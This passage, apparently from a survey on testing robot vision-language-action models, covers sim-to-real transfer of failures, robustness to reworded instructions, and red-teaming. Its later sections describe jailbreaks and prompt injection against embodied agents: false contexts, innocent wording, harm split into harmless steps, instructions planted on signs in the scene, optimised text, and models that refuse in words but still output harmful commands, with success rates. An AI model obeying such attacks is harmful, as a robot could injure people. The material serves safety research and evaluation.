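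A simulator can come close to a robot's average real score without predicting which scenes will go badly. In another test of π0, with easier starting positions, the average score was 0.98 on the real robot and 0.93 in simulation, but the correlation between the real and simulated scores of individual scenes was −0.05. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, and the extra simulations brought no benefit.

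Badithela and colleagues call predicting the outcome of one specific starting position "extremely challenging". They had to average many simulated runs to get useful correlations. For every real starting position, they simulated 20 slightly different ones within a 2 by 2 cm square. Red-teamers could vary the starting position of each failure they find in the same way. If a failure disappears when, for example, a mug moves by a centimetre, a tester will have trouble reproducing it on hardware, because nobody can place a mug that precisely. The failure could still matter, because mugs in a kitchen stand in many different places.

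The correction has limits that matter for safety. It requires randomly chosen scenes, so it doesn't work on results found by searching for the worst cases. The simulated and real scenes must also come from the same source. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from digital libraries and had to assume that these objects resembled the real ones. Rare accidents are the hardest problem, because a small number of real trials will probably miss them. If a robot injures someone in one of 1,000 runs, there is a 94% chance that 60 real trials will include no injury, so those trials can't show whether the simulated injury rate is accurate.

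### Rebuilding simulated failures on hardware

The most direct way to test whether a simulated failure recurs on a real robot is to build the failing scene and run the robot in it, as Fremont and colleagues did with a car and a pedestrian dummy. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with deformed objects in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. Their search slightly deforms an object in the simulator, measures how often the robot fails with it, and repeats the process on the shapes that caused the most failures. They then 3D-printed two deformed plugs and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times.

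| Object | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal plug | 96% | 90% |
| First deformed plug | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second deformed plug | 45% | 55% |

The exact 95% confidence interval for the second deformed plug is about 38% to 71%, so even the largest difference in the table may be due to chance. The researchers also printed a deformed mustard bottle and a deformed screwdriver for a different robot. That robot's success rate fell from 80% to 30% with the bottle, and from 90% to 35% with the screwdriver, in 20 trials each.

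This is the best available evidence that failures found by a search can recur on a robot arm. All four printed shapes caused serious problems, and the undeformed objects give a baseline for the recurrence rate. But four shapes are a small sample, and the researchers didn't print deformed shapes that the robot had handled well in simulation, so the experiment can't reveal failures that the simulation missed. Neither robot took instructions in words. One inserted plugs, so its failures were failed tasks rather than injuries. It also worked from measured positions instead of camera images, so unrealistic lighting or textures couldn't mislead it as they could a VLA model.

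Choromanski and colleagues looked for failures that could hurt someone. A language model proposed scenes and requests, and another model kept only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, the danger had to depend on both the image and the request, and something had to be ambiguous, such as which bottle the user meant or where to hold a knife. They left out requests that are obviously dangerous before the robot moves, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those.

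In one generated video, the request was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a human hand next to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour when these scenes were rebuilt with props.

Choromanski and colleagues don't report a recurrence rate, the number of generated failures they tried to reproduce, or the number of real runs per scene. Even if they tried only these two scenes and picked them at random, two recurrences out of two would be compatible with a true recurrence rate as low as 22%. The examples show that a video model can reveal a real danger, but not how many of its predicted failures are false alarms.

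Zhang and colleagues ran their knife and obstacle tests on real Franka arms controlled by π0 and π0.5. The arms had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and they succeeded in over 90% of runs without hazards. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs, with ten runs per task.

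The real-robot runs confirm that the accidents RedVLA looks for also happen outside the simulator. They don't show how often failures found in simulation recur on real robots, because Zhang and colleagues don't describe the real scenes as copies of ones that the search had found. The sample is also small, and nine unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. A simulator also doesn't have to be very accurate to reproduce these accidents, since a robot that doesn't avoid obstacles will hit a cup in its path whether or not the friction and lighting are right. They probably transfer better than accidents that depend on exactly how an object slips.

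Zhao and colleagues also used a real arm, but they tested whether further training on difficult simulated scenes improves a model. They first trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations of two tasks, picking out a bowl in the middle of the table and picking out one next to a plate. They then used Q-DEG to search for difficult scenes in 832 simulated runs and trained the model further on its successes in those scenes. For a fair comparison, they also gave the original model extra training on its old demonstrations. In 20 real-arm trials per model and task, the original model often moved to the same wrong spot, while the one retrained on Q-DEG's scenes reached the right bowl more reliably.

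The result shows that training on scenes from a search can help a real robot, but nobody rebuilt those scenes to check whether the same failures happen in reality. Training can help even when the simulated scenes are unrealistic. Li and colleagues describe domain randomization, a common technique in which developers vary a simulator's settings during training so that the robot copes better with the real world. Seeing bowls in many places may have taught the model to look for the bowl instead of memorising a position, even if it would not have failed in any of those scenes in reality.

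Goel and colleagues ran a stronger test. They retrained the plug-inserting robot in simulation on each deformed plug and tried the same printed plug on the real arm before and after. The success rate rose from 22.5% to 90% with the first plug and from 55% to 82.5% with the second. These results support the claims that failures found in simulation also occur on the real robot and that retraining in simulation reduces them.

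Measuring how often a VLA model's simulated failures recur on a real robot would not take very long. A tester could draw 20 scenes at random from those that failed in simulation and 20 from those that passed, and run each five times on the real robot. At two minutes per run, the 200 runs would take less than seven hours, plus the time to set up the scenes. Including the passing scenes would show whether scenes that fail in simulation are more likely to fail on the real robot, and would give a first estimate of how many dangers the simulator misses.

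### Contact, soft objects and people

A test of an automated car usually ends when the car touches something, but almost every task for a robot arm involves contact, so the simulator has to remain accurate after the gripper closes. Li and colleagues list some of the object properties it requires, including centre of mass and friction. Small errors in these properties can change the outcome. For example, one of the deformed plugs tested by Goel and colleagues failed because it turned in the gripper when it touched the socket, and how easily a plug turns depends on friction. Goel and colleagues warn that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, and that their good results may not carry over to other tasks.

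Measuring harm is harder than measuring task success because the tester needs to know the force of the contact as well as its location. In the spring model that Zanella and colleagues use for impacts, the peak force is proportional to the square root of the stiffness. An impact that produces 200 N with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m produces 100 N with 12,500 N/m. If the simulated hand's stiffness is wrong by a factor of four, the simulation may therefore show an injury where the real touch would be harmless, or miss a real injury.

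Soft objects and liquids are harder to simulate than rigid objects because they change shape while the robot handles them. A full mug can spill without the arm touching anyone, and a dishcloth can catch on a knife and pull it off the table. Choromanski and colleagues use generated video partly because such materials, and people, are hard to simulate. But video doesn't include forces, so testers can't use it to check whether contact with a person stays within pain limits. A viewer can see the gripper touch a hand but can't tell whether it presses with 20 N or 200 N.

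The largest gap is that none of the hardware trials described here had a person reach into the arm's path. In the mug scenario, the danger comes from a hand that starts to move after the arm does. Majumdar and colleagues had someone stand near the table, which tests whether a bystander distracts the robot. Choromanski and colleagues used props for the hand scene, but a prop can't pull away when the gripper comes close or reach for the block at the same time as the robot. A motor could move a dummy hand along paths recorded from real people, much as a motor pulled the pedestrian dummy across the test track. A sensor inside the hand could measure the force. The timing would be realistic, but the dummy wouldn't react to what the robot does.

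## Testing different wordings of an honest instruction

The robot searches described so far change the scene and keep the instruction fixed. But people who mean no harm ask for the same mug in many ways, such as "Bring me my mug", "Could you grab the blue one for me?" or "mug pls". A robot that handles one wording safely may respond differently to another, so testers also need to vary the wording.

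Robots usually learn from very few wordings. In LIBERO, each task has only one instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train a model on the ten sentences of a LIBERO suite and then test it on exactly the same ten. *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues) found repetitive language in several robot datasets. In that paper's test on LIBERO's long tasks, minor changes in sentence structure cut OpenVLA's success rate by over 50%.

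### Why wording is a difficult parameter

Sorting distances into bins relies on nearby values giving similar results. Sentences have no natural order or range, so they have no obvious bins. A small edit can change the task, as when "put the bowl on the plate" becomes "put the plate on the bowl", while rewording the instruction as a much longer and more polite request may leave the task unchanged.

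Embeddings could provide a scale for rewordings, because a program can use them to calculate how similar a new sentence is to the one used in training. Li and colleagues found that more similar rewordings tended to do less damage with the original OpenVLA, with a correlation of 0.47 over 210 rewordings. The relationship was weak for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, and absent for π0.5. A tester therefore can't assume that a sentence is easy for a robot just because it resembles one from its training.

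### What makes a rewording fair

A failure shows a weakness in the robot only if the new sentence meets three conditions:

- It has the same goal as the original, with no requirement added or dropped.
- The robot can carry it out in the scene. The objects it mentions are there, and only one of them fits the description.
- A person might plausibly say it.

"Bring me the mug without touching the table" breaks the first condition. "Bring me the mug" breaks the second if there are two mugs and nothing shows which one the person means. The robot should then ask which mug they want, and testing such clarifying questions requires a separate pass criterion.

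Software is not yet reliable at checking the first condition. Li and colleagues had one language model reword instructions and another reject rewordings that changed the task. One of the researchers then read the 240 rewordings used in the tests and judged that 78 of them, or 32%, changed the task anyway. This is one person's judgment, and leaving out those 78 made little difference to the average results. But an engineer investigating a single failure needs to know whether the rewording changed the task, so a person should read at least every wording that a tester reports as a failure.

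For the third condition, testers can ask people to write instructions. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (2026), Srikanth, Liang and colleagues showed 40 participants pictures of a scene before and after a task and asked them to write an instruction for the task. Pictures are better than a written task description because people tend to reuse words they have just read.

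### Embodied Red Teaming

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, automated the search for difficult wordings. Their method, ERT, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives a picture of the scene and a brief task label, such as "turn off light".
2. It writes five sets of instructions that should describe the task correctly, resemble what users would say, and still be hard for the robot.
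3. A program keeps the set whose sentences differ most from one another, as measured by embeddings.
4. The robot tries each instruction in a simulator.
5. The instructions that failed go into the next request to GPT-4o as examples, and the cycle repeats.

GPT-4o can use the picture to refer to what is on the table. If a can is the only object there, "pick up the stuff on the table" is a fair way to ask for it.

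Karnik and colleagues tested a robot model called 3D-Diffuser on two simulated benchmarks. On CALVIN, which has 27 tasks and about 15 human-written instructions for each, its success rate fell from about 90% to 53%. On RLBench, whose instructions follow templates, it fell from 79% to 3%. The researchers suspect that training on template sentences caused the larger drop. Wordings refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of another model, GR-1, so the weaknesses were not specific to one system. OpenVLA picked up a Coke can in 76% of runs with the benchmark's instruction and in 31% with ERT's.

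These models are now old, and the instructions may have caused some of the failures. ERT relied on its request to GPT-4o to keep the instructions fair. One of the worst results, a 7% success rate, is listed under the task "push into drawer", but the instruction was to find the drawer and "open it fully", so a robot that obeyed would have failed the test. Other failures are harder to blame on the instructions. 3D-Diffuser never managed to open a drawer when told to grip the handle gently and "pull it towards yourself", which is a normal instruction.

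Like Q-DEG, ERT mostly measured task completion. But Karnik and colleagues also saw a robot knock objects off the table after harmless requests, such as one to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place.

### Searching for varied wordings

ERT selects its examples only by whether they failed, so it can miss whole styles of speech. Srikanth and colleagues developed Q-DIG, a quality-diversity search over instructions that complements Q-DEG, the search over scenes by Zhao and colleagues. Q-DIG's archive has one cell for each of eight styles:

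- step-by-step instructions
- uncommon vocabulary
- phrasing meant for a human listener
- vague adverbs such as "carefully"
- unnecessary detail about how to move
- wordiness
- casual speech
- references to senses the robot may lack.

In each round, GPT-4o takes a sentence from the archive and the picture of the scene and rewrites the sentence in a chosen style. The robot tries the new wording several times, and a language model decides which style it really belongs to. Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring wording. With a success rate *s*, the score is

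*J* = *s*(1 − *s*).

The score is highest at *s* = 0.5. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score to discourage sentences that no longer describe the task. Like Q-DEG's rule, though, it gives zero to a fair test that the robot always fails, such as "pull it towards yourself" with 3D-Diffuser. Success rates of 20% and 80% get the same score, so a tester should also keep the success rates.

Q-DIG's instructions covered more than 90% of the styles, while those from ERT and from plain rephrasing by a language model each covered less than 40%. This is partly because only Q-DIG was designed to target these styles. The 40 participants provided more independent evidence. They ranked Q-DIG's sentences as the most human-like on average, but their separate ratings showed no significant difference between Q-DIG and plain rephrasing.

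The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Goal before any retraining. The last three rows use two new wordings for each of ten tasks, with 50 runs per wording.

| Wording | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Plain rephrasing | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| ERT | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

Testing only plain rephrasings would have missed most of the problem for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Retraining on other Q-DIG wordings raised the success rates in the last row to 88.9%, 73.4% and 55.1%, but lowered GR00T's success rate with the original instructions from 77.0% to 64.8%.

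Srikanth and colleagues also tried four of Q-DIG's wordings for "push the coke can" on a real arm, with ten runs each. The arm succeeded in 0, 8, 5 and 10 runs, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 out of ten in simulation. These results cover only one task, but they suggest that failures caused by wording can carry over to hardware. Such failures may carry over more easily than those that depend on friction or lighting, because the sentence is the same in simulation and on hardware.

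Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, instead use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a model that rewrites instructions and earns a reward when the robot fails. To keep the attacker from repeating one kind of rewrite, their method, DAERT, scores each partial sentence by the average result of its possible continuations rather than the best result. The attacker therefore favours openings that can lead to many different failures. Its instructions reduced the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%.

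Like other search results, that figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, and some of the wordings may not be fair. A summary on the website Failure First describes three filters, which check the format, require a minimum similarity to the original meaning, and limit the length to 50 words. In an example it gives, which apparently passed all three, "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket" became a request to turn the carton the right way for insertion and lower it gently without disturbing anything on the floor. The new sentence adds requirements, and few people would say it to a robot.

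### Models that act on the picture

A robot can also pass a rewording test because the words barely affect what it does. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the model can learn to perform that task whenever it sees the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with an inequality from information theory:

*I*(instruction; action | scene) ≤ *H*(instruction | scene).

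The left-hand side measures how strongly action and instruction are linked beyond what the scene explains. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If the scene reveals the instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and the training data give no reason to use the words.

To test this, Lian and colleagues trained models without instructions. On 24 household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, a model trained this way succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for one that received instructions. On three of LIBERO's four suites, the model without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. On the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, where ten different tasks share one scene, it scored 9.8%, about the same as guessing, while the model with instructions scored 97.4%. These results show that many benchmark tasks can be solved without language, but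 they do not show that a model trained with instructions does not use them.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested models that had received instructions in training. When they replaced a request for salad dressing with random letters, the robot moved almost exactly as before. They concluded that the instruction contributed little. Their benchmark also contains reworded instructions and new goals, but its released code had a serious error. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain that the code took the instruction from a file name, so the robot received the original sentence even when the simulator was checking for a new goal. They corrected the error and obtained these success rates for π0.5:

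| LIBERO suite | Original | Reworded | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 17.0% |

The third column shows that π0.5 often can't follow a new instruction, although the first two columns alone would suggest that it copes very well with language.

Even so, language has some effect on these models. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences lowered the success rates of all four models tested on LIBERO. Chen and colleagues watched 381 runs of π0.5 after changing the instruction or the scene. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of them and performed a different task from its training in 15%. In one case, the instruction was to put a plate on the cabinet, and the robot put a bowl there. The words influenced which memorised movement the robot performed,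 but it was not the requested one. In a kitchen, such a robot could smoothly deliver the hot mug after someone asked for the cold one.

### A control that changes the goal

Testers can detect this problem by keeping the scene fixed and changing what they ask for. In the mug scenario, they would add a spoon to the table and give the robot three instructions, each from the same starting position: the standard request for the mug, a reworded version of it, and a request for the spoon. A robot that fetches the mug all three times hasn't shown that it can cope with rewording, because it also fetched the mug when asked for the spoon.

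Li and colleagues turn this comparison into a number. They give the robot the instruction for another task but still check whether it completes the original one. If *S* is the success rate with the right instruction and *W* the rate with the wrong one, then

language share = (*S* − *W*) / *S*.

If a rewording confuses the robot no more than a wrong instruction does, it can lower the success rate by at most *S* − *W*. OpenVLA-OFT has a language share of 2% on LIBERO-Object, so a rewording test there can reveal a loss of only about 2 percentage points, however fragile the model's handling of language is. The table compares the language share with the loss caused by one reworded instruction.

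| Model and suite | Language share | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 2% | none detectable |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100% | 10.4 points |
| π0.5, Object | 67% | none detectable |
| π0.5, Goal | 100% | 7.2 points |
| Original OpenVLA, Goal | 100% | 36.8 points |

A model can depend entirely on the instruction in one test suite and hardly at all in another. According to Failure First, Tong and colleagues left π0.5 out of their tests because it succeeded even when told to take no action. The model would have been a suitable subject on LIBERO-Goal, which Srikanth and colleagues used because models had solved other LIBERO suites from the images alone.

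Dividing the loss from rewording by *S* − *W* makes models easier to compare. The original OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.6% to 47.6% when the instruction was reworded and to 2.4% when it was wrong. Rewording therefore removed 38.0 / 83.2 = 46% of the success that depended on the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, the same calculation gives 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5.

The language share is an upper bound, because a wrong instruction can mislead a robot that would have managed without one. It also doesn't show whether the robot followed the wrong instruction, so testers should score that instruction's goal too. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) does this with 50 new tasks, most of them in familiar LIBERO layouts. It records whether the gripper touches the named object, even if the robot doesn't finish the task. This separates a robot that goes for the wrong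 object from one that chooses correctly but drops it.

The new goal must be achievable, or every robot will seem to ignore it. Chen and colleagues checked that their goals were achievable with a simple program that read the target's name from the instruction and had access to every object's position. It completed 90 of 100 runs with new goals on LIBERO-Object, where π0.5 succeeded in 11% of runs.

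The control is also useful after retraining, because a model could become robust to rewording by relying less on the words. Li and colleagues retrained the original OpenVLA on reworded instructions, and the 38-point loss disappeared. Given a wrong instruction, the retrained model completed the original task in only 2.8% of runs, so it had not started to ignore the instruction. The same amount of extra training on the original sentences left a loss of 32 points.

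### Coverage dimensions for wording

π0.5's loss on LIBERO-Goal was 1.8 points with LIBERO-PRO's rewordings, 7.2 with those of Li and colleagues, and about 30 with Q-DIG's. The researchers used different versions of the model, but the choice of sentences probably explains much of the difference. A statement that a robot "handles rewording" therefore means little without a description of the wordings.

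Testers can provide one by sorting sentences along several dimensions. The six dimensions below are a proposal. The last column shows losses for the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Dimension | Possible values | Studies that varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, German, a mixture | None of those described here |
| Specificity | Brief, complete, step by step | Karnik and colleagues; Srikanth and colleagues |
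| Reference to objects | Usual name, synonym, feature, location | Karnik and colleagues (rare synonyms) |
| Tone | Neutral, polite, casual, urgent | Srikanth and colleagues (casual); Li and colleagues (polite, 28.0 points) |
| Errors | None, typing errors, misheard words | Li and colleagues (typing errors and capitals, 28.8 points) |
| Sentence structure | Command, question, statement | Li and colleagues (restructured sentences, 48.0 points) |

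The words used for objects deserve particular attention. When Li and colleagues reworded instructions but kept every object reference intact, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal. They report that the same model lost about 33 points on the same suite with another benchmark, LIBERO-Para, mostly because LIBERO-Para changed the words for objects. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 on two tasks that differ only in the landmark identifying the right bowl. Training on a few different landmark words helped the robot finish one of the tasks when the instruction used synonyms absent from that training.

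Errors in an instruction are a safety matter because a robot may still act on an instruction it cannot understand. According to *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 carry out one default task on LIBERO-Goal when they receive gibberish or no text. If a microphone picks up half a sentence over a running tap, the robot should stay still or ask for clarification. Tests should therefore include some inputs that no longer contain a usable request, and score them separately from fair rewordings.

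No one has systematically studied urgent wording either, although people are likely to speak urgently when something is already going wrong. Li and colleagues used only English rewordings written by a language model. They say that sentences written by people would be a stronger test.

Sorting wordings by dimension also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose that reference and tone have four values each and the other four dimensions have three each. These values form 1,296 combinations, but as few as 16 sentences could include every pair of values. Adding these dimensions to the mug scenario leaves the minimum for covering all pairs at 72 runs, while adding an unsorted list of 20 wordings would raise it to 180.

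But the sentences in a bin vary more than the distances in a bin. "Could you pass me the cup?" and "Would you mind handing over the cup?" fall into the same cell, yet a robot may obey one and not the other. Testers should write several sentences for each cell they use and replace some of them for every new version of the robot, so that developers can't train it on the test sentences.

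## Where adversarial prompts fall outside scenario coverage

The six wording dimensions describe how people talk to a robot when they mean no harm. Someone who wants the robot to injure a person uses the same microphone or keyboard, but looks for whatever words will work. Choromanski and colleagues left obviously dangerous requests out of their search because a separate filter could reject them. Such filters stop many attacks, but an attacker can change a refused request and try again.

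### Why attacks have no exposure rate

Scenario-based testing cannot say how likely a successful attack is, because an attacker violates its assumptions:

1. Coverage needs a test space that testers can describe in advance, and a failure rate also needs the frequency of each part of it.
2. Those frequencies must not depend on where the system fails. Other drivers don't cut in more often because a particular car handles cut-ins badly.
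3. An attacker chooses an input because the robot fails on it, looks for another when the maker blocks the first, and repeats whatever works.
4. The frequency of an input therefore depends on the robot's weaknesses, and a sentence that honest users almost never say can become the one the robot hears most.

The exposure term *P*(*x*) in importance sampling loses its meaning when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a strange sentence makes up one in a million honest requests and leads to harm half the time. It adds 0.5 × 0.000001, or 5 in 10 million, to the failure rate in honest use. An attacker who knows the sentence sends only that sentence and succeeds 50% of the time. In general, the attacker's success rate is the largest chance of harm *f*(*x*) among the inputs the attacker can find, and it doesn't depend on *P*. Random testing is also little help, because a million random honest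 requests have a 37% chance of not including that sentence.

Repeating an attack raises its success rate further. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested prompt injections on a software agent that ran on a Claude model from October 2024. Prompt injections are instructions placed in material that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's instructions. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate over five harmful tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. The technology news site VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, one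 attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

A person standing beside a robot may be noticed before making 200 attempts, but anyone can buy the same model and practise at home.

Attackers also adapt to the defence. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the 2024 model using some office tasks, then tested them on others. The strongest earlier attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

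Newer defences have the same problem. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that almost always stopped a fixed jailbreak failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered only 40 that were already known to be vulnerable. These experiments used chatbots and software agents instead of robots, but they still support the rule that *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) adopts for its own measurements. Under that rule, each defence is tested with an attacker who knows how it works, and any case where this wasn't possible is reported.

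### Five kinds of input that scenario databases miss

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a robot in a simulated household. They took 300 unsafe instructions covering ten types of risk, such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and disguised or extended them in five ways. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, the robot carried out the harm in 47.7% of runs on average. Their main results don't include runs with the original instructions, so they don't show how many the planner would have obeyed without an attack.

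Reframed requests hide a harmful goal behind a false context or innocent wording. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a false context led to harm in 55.3% of runs, and innocent wording did so in 32.4%. A scenario database could contain the resulting accident, but its developers can't list every framing that might lead a model to cause it.

**Harm split into harmless steps** is difficult to detect because each step could be part of an ordinary task. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of attacks, describes an attack of this kind called Blindfold, which its developers tested in simulation and on a real robot. A tester may have tested every step and found it safe, yet still miss the danger because it comes from the order of the steps, as with the fork and the microwave. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with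 the number of steps.

**Conversations over several turns** make the input space even larger. The six dimensions for honest wording allow 1,296 combinations for one sentence, about 1.7 million for two and 2.2 billion for three. Researchers have hardly studied this kind of attack on robots, and only two of the 58 studies in the survey concern earlier conversation, stored memory or other background material. Liu and colleagues warn that a robot with long-term memory could keep using a false entry in many later tasks. Most testers reset the robot before every run, so they would never see this.

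**Instructions placed in the scene** can be on a sign, a label or a screen. The robot reads the text correctly but treats it as an order. Ten of the 58 studies cover this. In tests by Lou and colleagues, misleading text in an extra image raised the share of wrong answers from 32.9% to 49.4%, and instructions in the question itself raised it to 64.8%. A tester can add signs to a kitchen scenario as objects, but the text on them is as open-ended as what a user says.

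**Optimised text** is produced by a program that searches for characters that change a model's behaviour, whether or not they mean anything. It led to harm in 53.2% of Wang and colleagues' runs, even though the program had optimised it on a different model. Nobody would type such text by accident, so it would not appear in records of what users say to their robots, and a tester of honest wording would rightly discard it as implausible.

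### RoboJailBench: listing harms instead of prompts

*RoboJailBench* organises its tests by what the attacker wants to happen. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract possible harms from the robot standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066. People then removed and merged categories and added others from accident reports, earlier research and Asimov's laws of robotics. The result is a list of 18 categories:

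- six of physical safety, including collisions, excessive force and crushing
- four of privacy, such as recording people without permission
- five of social harm, including discrimination and deception
- three of illegal activity: theft, trespassing and the misuse of dangerous materials.

For each category, the researchers wrote five pairs of goals and generated an image in which both goals of a pair are possible. In one pair, the robot hands over an object either gently or with excessive force. They also added pairs to 500 images from five existing collections, four from robotics and one from driving. The harmless goals are useful because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. If *S* is the share of harmful goals that the model rejects and *U* the share of harmless goals it accepts, the combined score is

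2 × *S* × *U* / (*S* + *U*),

which is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that accepts everything.

Without an attack, the five models that Yeke and colleagues tested rejected 88.4% to 98.3% of harmful goals and accepted 94.9% to 99.5% of harmless ones. The researchers then attacked the model that rejected the fewest harmful goals, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. They used innocent wording, false context, demands that the model output actions even if it refuses in words, and an automated search in which another model keeps revising the request. The table shows how often the undefended model accepted the 90 harmful goals the researchers wrote themselves.

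| Type of harm | Innocent wording | False context | Demand for actions | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (30 goals) | 100% | 3% | 3% | 83% |
| Privacy (20) | 95% | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Social harm (25) | 96% | 8% | 12% | 68% |
| Illegal activity (15) | 80% | 7% | 0% | 87% |

Success rates differ far more between attacks than between harms. A tester who used only the demand for actions could report covering all 18 categories with a success rate of 8%. With innocent wording instead, coverage would be the same but the success rate would be 94%.

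Success also depended on the setting. Innocent wording worked for 99% of images from one robotics collection and 29% from another. Some of this difference did not come from attacks, since the model accepted 35% of the harmful goals in the first collection as originally written, perhaps because their harm was less obvious.

Yeke and colleagues tried two defences: a written reminder that the situation is real, and RoboGuard, a program that checks the robot's plan against safety rules. The next table gives averages over the six sets of images.

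| Defence | Harmful goals rejected, average of four attacks | Harmful goals rejected, strongest attack | Harmless goals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 24.4% | 93.7% |
| Reminder | 65.9% | 27.9% | 97.8% |
| RoboGuard | 65.1% | 24.4% | 100% |

Both defences seem to improve safety without making the robot less useful, but they do little against an attacker who uses innocent wording, the strongest attack. The reminder mainly helps against false contexts, as one would expect from its content. RoboGuard helps against the automated search but stopped none of the 444 attacks with innocent wording that had succeeded without a defence. Yeke and colleagues note that it sometimes lost words such as "violently" when translating a request into a plan, so it checked something milder than the request. They also counted an attack on RoboGuard as successful only if it had succeeded without a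 defence, so RoboGuard could not look worse than having no defence.

### Saying "okay" and doing harm

In *RoboJailBench*, the model sees one image and answers "okay" or "deny". No robot moves, and the model doesn't have to produce a workable plan. Four of the attacks also appear in Wang and colleagues' household simulator, where a run counts as a successful attack only if the harm happens.

| Attack | *RoboJailBench*: model accepted the goal | Simulator: robot caused the harm |
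|---|---|---|
| Innocent wording | 75.6% | 32.4% |
| False context | 21.6% | 55.3% |
| Demand for actions | 9.0% | 48.1% |
| Automated search | 56.7% | 49.7% |

The attack that most often got the model to approve a request caused the least harm in the simulator. The models and tasks differed between the two tests, so the attacks may not explain the whole reversal. Part of it makes sense, though, because the model in *RoboJailBench* judges whether a request is malicious, and innocent wording hides the malice. In the simulator, the same wording may be so vague that the resulting plan misses the harmful goal. The attack that demands actions has the opposite effect, since a model can refuse in words and still output the commands.

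Liu and colleagues list three conditions for a physical attack to succeed: the model accepts the goal, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot can carry out the plan. They argue that counting every failure to refuse as a successful attack overestimates the danger, while the table suggests that counting every refusal as safe can underestimate it. Testers should therefore report the success rate at each stage, the last of which matters most for a robot that moves.

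### The case for safeguards that understand context

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran, Barez and colleagues argue that robots need layered safeguards that take account of context. A chatbot can treat bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever asks, but a robot has to recognise when its surroundings make an ordinary request dangerous. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an article from GRASP Lab, where several of the researchers work, lists three safeguards: explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages between the request and the movement, and training data that shows when an action is safe.

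If the danger depends on the combination of request and scene, a tester who tries a thousand prompts in one empty kitchen has covered few of the dangerous combinations. The scene layers of a scenario database let the tester repeat an attack with a child at the table or a pan on the stove.

Current guardrails are far from context-aware. Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails. The table shows how often four configurations of three of them intervened in attacked runs and in safe tasks.

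| Guardrail | Intervened in attacked runs | Intervened in safe tasks | Harm, average attack | Harm, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 19.5% | 3.4% | 35.6% | 41.8% |
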